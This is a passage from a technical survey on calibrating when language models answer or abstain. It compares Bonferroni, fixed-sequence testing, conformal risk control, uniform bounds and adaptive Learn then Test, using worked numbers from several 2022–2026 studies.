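Bonferroni did worse in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Five versions of a language model with 8 billion parameters answered 500 competition problems. The researchers kept 2,326 answers, of which 99 were wrong. They then ran automatic checks that need no answer key, such as solving the problem again and comparing the results. A schedule combines such checks into a rule for showing or withholding an answer. For example, one schedule shows an answer only if three fresh attempts all agree with it.

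The researchers fixed a family of 23 schedules and tested each at level 0.05/23, with a limit of 1.5% on the error rate among shown answers. When they treated every answer as an independent case, the Bonferroni-corrected test certified a schedule in all 15 splits of the data. The selected schedules showed 76.1% of answers on average, and their error rate on test data stayed within the limit in every split.

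Answers to the same problem are not independent, however, so the calibration was repeated with one answer per problem. Drawing these answers 20 times for each of the 15 splits gave 300 calibration sets. Bonferroni certified no schedule in any of them. Fixed-sequence testing certified a schedule in 23 sets with one order and in 22 with another. Both orders were based on the measured reliability of the checks, one using problems that appeared in neither calibration nor testing and the other using a different benchmark.

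Bonferroni could not have certified any schedule at a 1.5% limit, even if every shown answer had been correct. At level 0.05/23, the exact test requires at least 406 shown answers without an error, but no schedule showed answers for more than 390 of the pool's 492 problems. A scan tests at level 0.05 and requires only 199, which was possible in the splits with the most calibration problems. The scans still succeeded in less than 8% of calibration sets, and no scan order certified anything at a 0.5% limit.

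The correction did prevent mistakes when there were more data. With all answers counted, a 0.5% limit and a family of 20 schedules, uncorrected testing certified a schedule in every split, but some of these schedules exceeded the limit on test data. Bonferroni certified a schedule in a third of the splits, and none of those exceeded it.

### Medical questions with unanimous answers

*Unanimously Wrong* also tests thresholds for selective risk, but uses Bonferroni instead of a scan. In its system, a language model answers each medical question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Agreement can't separate the correct unanimous answers from the wrong ones, so the researchers used a score based on whether the eight explanations support one another and whether the answer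 holds up against contrary evidence.

Unanimous and contested questions were calibrated separately, with 20 thresholds for each group, so each of the 40 tests had a level of 0.05/40. With a 15% error limit, the certified rule answered an average of 55.3% of the unanimous questions over 50 random splits, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 50 splits. With 875 calibration questions instead of about 373, the rule answered 89.2%. The larger set also made it possible to certify a 10% limit, but the rule then answered only 21.9% of questions.

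*Unanimously Wrong* reports no results for a scan, but the counts support its argument that a single early error would end the scan. The strictest threshold accepts the top 5% of about 373 calibration questions, or about 18. If the two groups split δ = 0.05 evenly, each scan tests at 0.025 and needs at least 23 questions without an error to pass, so it fails at its first step even if all 18 answers are right. Starting at the top 10% instead gives 37 questions and allows one error. If 9% of those answers are wrong on average, the scan passes this step only about 14% of the time.

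Separating unanimous from contested questions mattered more than the choice between procedures. When the researchers pooled them, Learn then Test certified nothing at any limit from 5% to 20%.

### A hierarchy of question groups

A developer may want each group of questions to meet the limit, not just the average. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arranged the groups in a tree and gave each its own threshold. The method tests each question against the threshold of its smallest group and, if the question doesn't pass, against that of the next larger group. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of groups in the tree.

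One test used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,172 school science questions, with a 10% risk limit and δ = 0.05. The tree had five nodes: all questions, the science domain, and easy, medium and hard questions. With the correction, the model answered 47.8% of questions and got 1.8% of those wrong. Without it, the model answered 58.4% and got 2.6% of those wrong. Neither version exceeded the limit in any of 500 random splits.

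The correction reduced the share of questions answered by 10.6 percentage points and prevented no observed failures. Part of that reduction was avoidable because every question belongs to the science domain, so two of the five nodes are the same group.

MMLU-Pro is a harder benchmark that covers 14 subject areas, so its tree has more nodes. Removing the correction there raised the share of splits that exceeded the limit from 0.6% to 14.0%. But the model answered at most 1.8% of the questions, so neither version would be very useful.

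The correction doesn't cover the choice of threshold within each node. Of 100 candidate thresholds, the method takes the most lenient one whose exact bound is within the limit, without correcting for the 100 or requiring the stricter thresholds to pass. This choice needs its own justification because the error rate among answered questions isn't monotone in the threshold. The experiment measures how much is lost by correcting for groups, but gives little information about how much would be lost by correcting for thresholds.

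### Several calibration examples from one source

All the procedures in these studies start from a p-value or bound for a single candidate, and the exact test assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws. The 5,037 alarms come from only 2,260 recordings. Alarms from one recording share a patient and a device, so if the network misjudges one, it is likely to misjudge the others. The mathematics data has nearly five answers per problem, and answers to the same problem are dependent in the same way.

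Dependence makes calibration sets with unusually few errors more common. If the 1,000 graded answers in the running example had come from such a pool, the number of wrong answers would have the same average but about 2.7 times the variance. A threshold with a true risk of exactly 0.10 passes the exact test at δ = 0.10 if at most 87 answers are wrong. By the normal approximation, this would happen in about 21% of calibration sets instead of 9%.

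The distortion is larger at the strict levels that Bonferroni uses. With 100 candidates, the same threshold passes only if it gives at most 71 wrong answers, which should happen at most 0.1% of the time. With the dependent answers, it would happen about 3% of the time, or 30 times as often. The Bonferroni correction allows for any dependence between candidates, but not for dependence between calibration cases.

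Lee and colleagues tried two simple repairs. One keeps a single answer per problem and averages the exact bound over 5,000 random choices of that answer. The other keeps all the answers but divides the counts of shown and wrong answers by the average number of answers shown per problem. For the schedule that showed the most answers, 10 of the 1,857 shown answers were wrong. The ordinary 95% upper bound was 0.91%, which is below the 1.5% limit, but the bound from single answers was 1.92% and the bound from scaled counts was 1.64%.

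Across 11 rules, counting problems instead of answers made the bounds 1.26 to 2.58 times as large. In simulations with correlated errors, a test using the scaled counts at the 5% level certified a bad rule no more than 3.6% of the time, and a test at the 0.22% level did so no more than 0.12% of the time. These simulations don't establish a general guarantee.

The safest solution is to collect more independent units, such as patients or problems, instead of more cases from each. Keeping related cases on the same side of a split prevents leakage between calibration and testing, but cases within the calibration set still depend on one another. VTaC has no patient identifiers, so recordings from the same patient may be on both sides of the split.

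### Why resampling can't check very small levels

Syed and Yasaei used a bootstrap to check the effect of dependence. They resampled whole recordings with replacement, computed the policy's risk on the resampled data, repeated this 2,000 times and took a high percentile of the risks as an upper bound. Using this bound changed none of their decisions, but they treat the bootstrap only as a sensitivity check.

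With 885 candidates, each test has a level of 0.05/885, or about 0.00006. The expected number of resamples in a tail that small is only 0.11 out of 2,000, so the percentile is just the largest resampled value. To expect even ten resamples in that tail would require about 177,000 draws. The bootstrap also fails when no suppressed alarm is genuine, because every resample then has zero risk and the bound is zero, whether the policy suppressed 20 alarms or 500.

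Simulating new data from a known model is easier. Lee and colleagues could check a level of 0.22% because they ran 200,000 simulations, in which about 440 false certificates would be expected at that level. The result is reliable only if the model describes the dependence correctly.

The overall failure probability δ is much larger than the individual test levels, so a few hundred independent datasets would be enough to check it. Most studies instead split one dataset repeatedly, and those splits are not independent. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold for all questions exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of splits, depending on the model, although δ was 0.05. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but an exact bound is valid at any sample size.

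Splitting one dataset into random halves can produce such a result even when the threshold is safe. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 questions, 500 in each half, and the model gets 89 of them wrong, an error rate of 8.9%. The threshold passes calibration if the calibration half has at most 38 errors, which leaves at least 51 in the test half, an error rate above 10%. This happens in about 9% of random splits. Choosing among 100 thresholds without a correction may also have made such failures more frequent.

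For the same reason, 500 splits without a violation are weaker evidence than 500 new datasets without one. If the splits were independent, they would rule out failure rates above about 0.6%. But they all reuse the same 1,172 questions, so they can't show how the method would do on another set of questions.

### What decided the outcome

Much of the disagreement between the studies is due to differences in how many cases each test could use. The table compares the number of cases available with the number the test needs if there are no errors.

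| Task and test | Risk limit | Test level | Error-free cases needed | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph labels, start of the scan | 20% | 0.1 | 11 | 4,000 |
| Alarms, start of the upward scan | 5% | 0.05 | 59 | 0 in 15 of 18 runs |
| Medical questions, scan from the top 5% | 15% | 0.025 | 23 | about 18 |
| Mathematics, one answer per problem, scan | 1.5% | 0.05 | 199 | at most 390 |
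| Mathematics, one answer per problem, Bonferroni | 1.5% | 0.0022 | 406 | at most 390 |

The scan worked where its early candidates accepted many cases, and it failed or would have failed where the most cautious candidates accepted almost none. Bonferroni failed on the mathematics problems because the sample was too small for the corrected level. Before labelling any data, a developer can compare how many cases each candidate accepts, because those counts depend only on the scores.

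Having enough cases doesn't ensure a certificate, as the scans on the mathematics problems show. When both procedures have enough cases, the differences are smaller. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues with GPT-5 mini, the share of answers shown was never more than 3.5 percentage points higher with ten starting points than with Bonferroni.

There is little evidence for choosing Bonferroni over a scan with a well-chosen starting point. The alarm study ran a scan only from the end where no cases are accepted, and the medical study ran none. Neither tested a scan that starts at a threshold chosen on separate unlabelled data so that enough cases are accepted. Such a scan would avoid both starting with no accepted cases and the Bonferroni correction, and it is the comparison most worth running next.

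## Guarantees of a different kind: average risk, all thresholds at once, testing in rounds

RCPS and Learn then Test (LTT) fix the risk limit in advance, use one calibration set and bound the probability of deploying a candidate whose risk exceeds the limit. Three other groups of methods each change one of these conditions. Conformal risk control limits the average risk instead. Uniform bounds let the developer choose the limit after seeing the results. Adaptive Learn then Test collects data in rounds and uses each round to decide what to test next.

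### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the (α, δ) guarantee with

E[L(λ̂; X, Y)] ≤ α,

where (X, Y) is a new case and the average runs over both the calibration set and the new case. There is no δ. If many developers each calibrated on their own 1,000 questions, their true risks would average at most 0.10, but any single developer's risk could be higher.

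Let B be the largest possible loss. The method selects

λ̂ = inf { λ : (n/(n + 1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α }.

This is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the new case had the worst possible loss. In the running example, the rule accepts a threshold if the number of wrong answers plus one, divided by 1,001, is at most 0.10. This allows up to 99 wrong answers, compared with 87 for RCPS with the exact test at δ = 0.10. A threshold with no errors needs only 9 calibration questions to pass, compared with 22 for the exact test.

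In return, the selected threshold's true risk exceeds the limit much more often. With a fine grid, it averages 0.0999 over calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.0095. It exceeds 0.10 in about 48% of calibration sets and 0.112 in about 10%.

The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold that the developer could compute only with the new case in hand:

1. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
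2. The new loss is at most B, so any λ that satisfies the rule also satisfies the condition in step 1. Therefore λ′ ≤ λ̂.
3. λ′ depends on the n + 1 cases but not on which of them is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss of the new case at λ′ is the average over all n + 1, which is at most α.
4. The new case's loss never rises with λ, so its loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.

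Step 4 needs a loss that is monotone on every case. The method also needs the most cautious setting to have a loss of at most α on every case. The cases don't have to be independent, as long as every order of them is equally likely. The proof doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so a fine grid does not weaken the guarantee.

The rule also keeps the average risk close to the limit α. If the cases are independent and their losses are non-negative and don't tend to jump at the same λ, the average risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 0.098 in the running example. In an experiment on outlining polyps in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1, the share of polyp pixels missed averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. With 4,000 MS COCO photographs, the share of labels missed averaged 0.0996.

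If several monotone risks each have a limit, the developer can calibrate a threshold for each and use the most cautious one. Every risk then meets its limit on average, because a more cautious threshold cannot raise it.

### What goes wrong without monotone losses

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how badly the rule can fail with an artificial family. The most cautious candidate always has zero loss. At every other candidate, the loss is an independent coin flip that gives 1 with probability p. All of these candidates are equally bad, but the rule accepts any of them whose flips happen to come out well. If one such candidate passes with probability q, the expected loss with N of them is

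p·(1 − (1 − q)^N).

Suppose p = 0.5, the limit is 0.10 and there are 20 calibration cases. A bad candidate passes if it makes at most one error, which has a probability of about 1 in 50,000. With 100,000 bad candidates, at least one passes in 86% of calibration sets, so the expected loss is 0.43. With p closer to 1 and a larger grid, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to the maximum.

In this family, the problem quickly becomes rare with more data. With 40 cases instead of 20, a bad candidate passes in only about 0.1% of calibration sets. Aldirawi, Li and Guo use the same family in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) to show that the outcome depends on how n compares with the logarithm of the grid size.

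One repair is to make every loss monotone by replacing its value at each λ with its highest value at that λ or any more cautious one. The guarantee then holds for any sample size, but the method can become useless. For example, selective risk can be written as an average in which declining a question counts as a loss of α. The most cautious threshold declines every question, so every adjusted loss is at least α. The adjusted average therefore never falls below α, and the rule always declines everything.

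A milder repair adjusts only the average curve. The 2022 paper proves that this controls the risk as n goes to infinity but leaves open whether it does so for finite samples. An example with two candidates shows that it can fail to. Suppose the cautious candidate has a constant loss of 0.099, and the other has a loss of 1 with probability 0.11 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 0.10, the second candidate passes if it makes at most 99 errors, which happens 14.4% of the time. The expected loss is 0.144 × 0.11 + 0.856 × 0.099 = 0.1006, slightly above the limit.

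### Stability and the finite-grid bound

Angelopoulos replaces step 4 of the proof with a condition on the selection rule that compares two average losses over n + 1 cases. The first is the average loss on each case when the selection rule runs on the other n. The second is the average loss at the candidate that a reference rule selects using all n + 1 cases. The selection rule is β-stable if the first average is at most β higher than the second in expectation. If the reference rule keeps its expected loss at or below α − β, a β-stable selection rule keeps its expected loss at or below α.

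Conformal risk control is 0-stable when losses are monotone, so this argument recovers the original guarantee. The coin-flip family is very unstable because, when the other n cases select a bad candidate, its loss on the left-out case is a fresh coin flip with probability p. The reference rule's candidate has an average loss of at most α.

For any loss between 0 and 1 and a grid of N candidates, Angelopoulos proves that the expected risk exceeds α by at most

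(√w + 1/√w) / (2√n),

where w is the larger solution of w·e^(−w) = 1/(4nN²). It is roughly 2 ln N + ln(4n), plus a small term.

Aldirawi and colleagues reach a similar result more directly. The selected candidate has an empirical risk of at most α unless the rule has fallen back on the last candidate, which they assume to be safe on average. Its true risk can therefore exceed α by no more than the largest gap between empirical and true risk anywhere on the grid. They bound the average size of this gap with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. For losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

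D = √(ln(2N)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n·ln(2N))).

The first term is the gap at which the union bound stops being trivial, and the second covers larger gaps. The developer can get an average risk of at most α by running the rule at α − D, provided that the last candidate's risk is at most α − D.

The logarithm of the grid size therefore appears in both bounds, as it did with Bonferroni. For 100 candidates, the table compares these bounds with the simple Hoeffding margin that Bonferroni uses at δ = 0.10.

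| Calibration cases | Stability bound | Finite-grid bound | Bonferroni margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

When the loss isn't monotone, limiting only the average risk gives almost no advantage. With 1,000 cases, D rises only from 0.056 to 0.088 when the grid grows from 100 candidates to a million. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the conformal rule can have an excess of order √(ln N/n), so a sharper proof could not remove this term for this rule.

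For a 0/1 loss, LTT can provide the same average guarantee while allowing more errors. With 1,000 questions and 100 thresholds, the finite-grid method has to run at 0.10 − 0.056 = 0.044, which allows 42 wrong answers. Suppose the developer instead runs LTT with a limit of 0.09 and δ = 0.01, and declines every question if no threshold passes. The average risk is then at most 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0991, even if every wrongly certified threshold leads to a wrong answer on every question. The exact test with Bonferroni allows 57 wrong answers at these settings. Aldirawi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the finite-grid bound. In an appendix, they also develop versions that use the variance, which would narrow the difference.

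The bound is tighter for smooth losses. Suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of λ, and the empirical risk crosses α once, with a slope of at least s. Angelopoulos shows that the excess is then at most K/(s(n + 1)), which shrinks much faster than 1/√n and doesn't depend on the grid. Neither this result nor a similar one by Aldirawi and colleagues covers a threshold whose loss is simply whether an answer is right or wrong, because that loss jumps as λ changes.

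Aldirawi and colleagues tested their method on detecting objects in MS COCO photographs, with 200 thresholds, 2,500 calibration images and a risk limit of 0.33. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. Over 3,000 random splits, the plain conformal rule had an average test risk close to 0.33 but exceeded the limit in 48% of splits. Their corrected rule exceeded it in about 1% of splits and reported 8.7 detections per image, compared with 5.1 for the plain rule. Making each loss monotone led to about 2% of splits exceeding the limit, but with 12.6 detections per image.

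A rule that limits only the average is expected to exceed the limit about half the time, so this doesn't show that the plain rule failed. The experiment also doesn't meet the condition for the corrected rule's exact guarantee. The correction is about 0.04, so the last candidate would need a risk of at most 0.29, but its measured risk was about 0.32.

### Stability in selective prediction

For selective risk, Angelopoulos measures stability by how far the selected threshold moves when the developer removes one case. Let K be the largest such move, counted in calibration cases between the old threshold and the new one. The rule is then β-stable with

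β = 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1).

With α = 0.10, 1,000 cases and an average K of 5, β is 0.009. K tends to be small if the confidence scores rank the answers well, because the error rate among accepted cases is then close to α only over a short range of thresholds. If the error rate is close to α at every threshold, one case can move the selected threshold a long way.

Angelopoulos estimates β by drawing many datasets from the calibration set with replacement and computing the difference in losses on each. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among accepted images, the estimate was 0.006. Correcting for it raised the accuracy from just under 90% to slightly above. LTT with δ = 0.1 was much more conservative, and its results varied more. For the share of wrongly marked pixels in polyp images, with 500 calibration cases, the estimate was 0.00007,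 and correcting for it made almost no difference.

These estimates have no proven guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that if the model answers a share r of questions, an excess of β in the average over all questions allows an excess of β/r in the error rate among the answered ones, which is the rate the user cares about. With β = 0.006 and r = 0.2, the excess is 0.03, so a 10% limit becomes 13%. The paper also constructs an example with independent cases where scanning every threshold and choosing the most lenient one that passes gives a risk above the target.

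Their own method searches only near a threshold that the developer already knows to be safe. The margin η of this anchor is the share of questions it answers, multiplied by the difference between α and its error rate. An anchor that answers 40% of questions with a 5% error rate has a margin of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 at a limit of 10%. The search may then add at most h calibration questions beyond the anchor, where

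(1 − α)·h ≤ (n + 1)·η·(1 − q),

and q is an upper limit on the probability that the anchor itself looks unsafe on the calibration set. With 1,000 questions and η = 0.02, q is about 0.08 and h is 20. The safety margin of the anchor pays for the possible errors on the extra questions.

If the developer doesn't know the margin, Wang and colleagues estimate it on independent data with a bound that holds for every possible anchor at once and depends on the logarithm of the number of anchors. In tests on three question-answering datasets, the method answered more questions than the anchor alone, but it was conservative when the anchor's margin was small.

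### Bounds that hold at every threshold

A uniform bound is above the true risk at every threshold λ simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer can then look at the whole curve, pick any threshold for any reason, and report the bound at that threshold as the risk limit. The RCPS guarantee doesn't cover this, because its proof uses the bound only at the edge of the safe region for a limit fixed in advance.

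In *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) measured how often a bound that is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance fails when the threshold is chosen from the calibration data. Using MS COCO photographs, they chose the threshold that minimised the sum of the share of labels missed and the share of absent labels wrongly reported on the calibration set. They then calculated a tight upper bound on the share of labels missed, as if the threshold had been fixed in advance. With δ = 0.1 and 300 or 500 calibration images, the true share exceeded this bound in 14% of 20,000 simulated calibrations.

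For losses between 0 and 1 that are monotone on every case, they prove that

R(λ) ≤ R̂(λ) + √(ln(e/δ)/(2n)) for all λ at once,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Simple Hoeffding for a single threshold has ln(1/δ) instead of ln(e/δ). The uniform bound therefore costs as much as a Bonferroni correction for e, or about 2.7, candidates, even if λ can take any value in an interval. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.10, the margin is 0.041, compared with 0.034 for one fixed threshold and 0.059 for Bonferroni with 100.

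For a 0/1 loss the factor e disappears, so the margin is the same as for one threshold. In the running example, each question that the model gets wrong stops counting as an error once the threshold passes the model's confidence score for that question. The curve of empirical risk therefore behaves like the cumulative distribution of these scores, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality from the 1950s bounds the error of such a curve. This argument no longer applies without monotone losses, because each candidate's empirical risk can then err in a different way.

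But the simple margin does not depend on the variance, so Bonferroni can still give a smaller bound when the risk is small. For 80 wrong answers out of 1,000, the uniform bound is 0.114, while the exact bound corrected for 100 thresholds is 0.110. For 500 wrong answers, the uniform bound is smaller, at 0.534 compared with about 0.549 for Bonferroni.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a sharper version called risk resampling. The developer repeatedly draws n cases from the calibration set with replacement, recomputes the whole risk curve, and records the largest amount by which the new curve falls below the original. The 1 − δ quantile of these gaps becomes the margin. This margin reflects how much the curve varies as a whole, taking into account that neighbouring thresholds share most of their errors. The guarantee holds only as n grows large. A restricted version ignores thresholds the developer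 would never use, which narrows the margin further. In the MS COCO experiment, the restricted version kept the failure rate within 10%, and with 500 images its reported limits were only about 0.01 higher on average than the invalid ones.

LTT has its own uniform bound, which doesn't need monotone losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived it in an appendix to *Learn then Test*. It has the form

R̂⁺ = R̂ + t·√(R̂ + η + t²/4) + t²/2,

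where η is a constant that the developer chooses in advance (unrelated to the anchor's margin) and t depends on n, δ and the size of the family. The margin is smaller when the empirical risk is small, which the simple Hoeffding margin doesn't allow for. The size of the family is the number of different patterns of losses that the candidates can produce on a dataset. For 4,000 photographs with 80 possible labels each, the share of wrong labels changes only when a label enters or leaves a set, so there are at most 320,001 patterns. The logarithm of this kind of number enters t.

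The researchers tried to make the constants as sharp as possible, but found that the bound is heavily conservative for the false discovery rate until n is around 100,000. Testing did better, as in their other comparisons. The table shows how many labels each method returned per MS COCO photograph with the limit on wrong labels set at 50% and δ = 0.1.

| Method | Median | 90th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
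|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 13 | 24 |
| Fixed-sequence testing, several starts | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| Fixed-sequence testing, one start | 6 | 13 | 26 |

The gaps are small at such a loose limit. The researchers suggest that testing performs better because a finite grid is an easier problem. A uniform bound must also hold at thresholds far from the limit, which doesn't help a developer who has already fixed α.

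### Adaptive Learn then Test

All the methods so far start with a complete calibration set, but some candidates take a lot of resources to evaluate. Testing a new prompt means running the language model again, and testing a robot's control policy means letting the robot act. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) therefore evaluates candidates in rounds and tests the promising ones in more rounds.

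A developer can't compute an ordinary p-value after every round and stop at the first one that passes, because each round gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck. Zecchin and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, that averages at most 1 if the candidate's risk exceeds α. Large values are evidence that the candidate is safe. The gambler's wealth in the betting game described earlier is an e-value. For a bad candidate, the wealth averages at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if that decision depends on the results, so the developer can keep sampling for as long as necessary. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives a p-value that is valid at every round.

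The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Choose which candidates to test next, using the wealth each has built up so far.
2. Observe their losses on new data and update their wealth.
3. Apply a multiple testing procedure to all candidates, and stop when enough of them pass or the rounds run out.

In their experiments, Zecchin and colleagues usually tested the uncertified candidate with the most wealth. With probability ε they instead tested a random uncertified one, so that an unlucky start wouldn't permanently exclude a good candidate. This is safe as long as the choice depends only on earlier rounds, because a bad candidate's wealth is then not expected to grow when it is tested. The losses can vary in any way along the family.

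To control the family-wise error rate with Bonferroni, the developer certifies a candidate when its wealth reaches N/δ, which is 1,000 for 100 candidates and δ = 0.10. A good candidate's wealth grows exponentially, so the number of rounds it needs grows with ln(N/δ), which is again logarithmic in the family size.

The developer can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad candidates among those certified. The e-BH procedure of Wang and Ramdas sorts the N candidates by wealth and certifies the top k, where k is the largest number for which each of the top k has wealth of at least N/(kδ). With 100 candidates and δ = 0.10, certifying 20 requires a wealth of only 50 each. The guarantee holds under any dependence among the candidates. As with the reliability graph for prompts, it applies to the list and not to the single candidate that the developer deploys from it.

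Zecchin and colleagues define the false discovery rate as an average over only the cases where at least one candidate passes. No useful procedure can keep that version below δ in general, because if all the candidates are bad, every candidate that passes is a false discovery. The e-BH guarantee covers the usual definition, which counts the proportion of false discoveries as zero when no candidate passes.

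### What testing in rounds saves

The first experiment compared 20 policies for controlling a simulated running robot, each trained with a different setting. A policy was reliable if its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.57. Each of the 5,000 rounds ran one policy for one simulated episode. With δ = 0.1 and family-wise error control, choosing policies at random certified 32% of the reliable ones, while the most adaptive rule, with ε = 0.25, certified 85%. With false discovery rate control, the shares were 40% and 85%.

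The second experiment tested prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a collection of short tasks, with an error limit of 20%. A larger Llama model wrote the prompts. The adaptive rule with ε = 0.25 found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, while random choice found less than 10%. When the aim was to pick the shortest reliable prompt after 2,000 rounds, the adaptive rule found the shortest ones at every accuracy target.

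In the robot experiment, the LTT baseline used p-values from the same betting game as the adaptive method, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing what to test. It doesn't show how adaptive testing compares with LTT using its strongest p-values. If the adaptive method chooses candidates at random and continues to the last round, it gives the same result as this baseline.

The savings disappear when one fixed sample scores every candidate. In the running example, the model answers 1,000 questions once, people grade the answers, and the developer can then count the errors at all 100 thresholds without running the model again. Concentrating on promising thresholds saves nothing, and stopping early only discards labels the developer already has. Betting can even lose power. With a constant stake, even the best one chosen in hindsight, the final wealth can reach 1,000 only if the model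 gives at most 66 wrong answers, whereas the exact test with Bonferroni allows up to 71.

If people haven't graded the answers yet, stopping early can still reduce the grading, although all thresholds share the same questions. Suppose a threshold has a true risk of 0.05 and the limit is 0.10. With the best stake for that risk, wealth grows by about 1.7% per question and reaches 1,000 after about 415 questions on average. A fixed sample with the exact test needs about 580 questions for a 90% chance of passing. In practice, the developer has to learn the stake from the data, which takes some extra questions.
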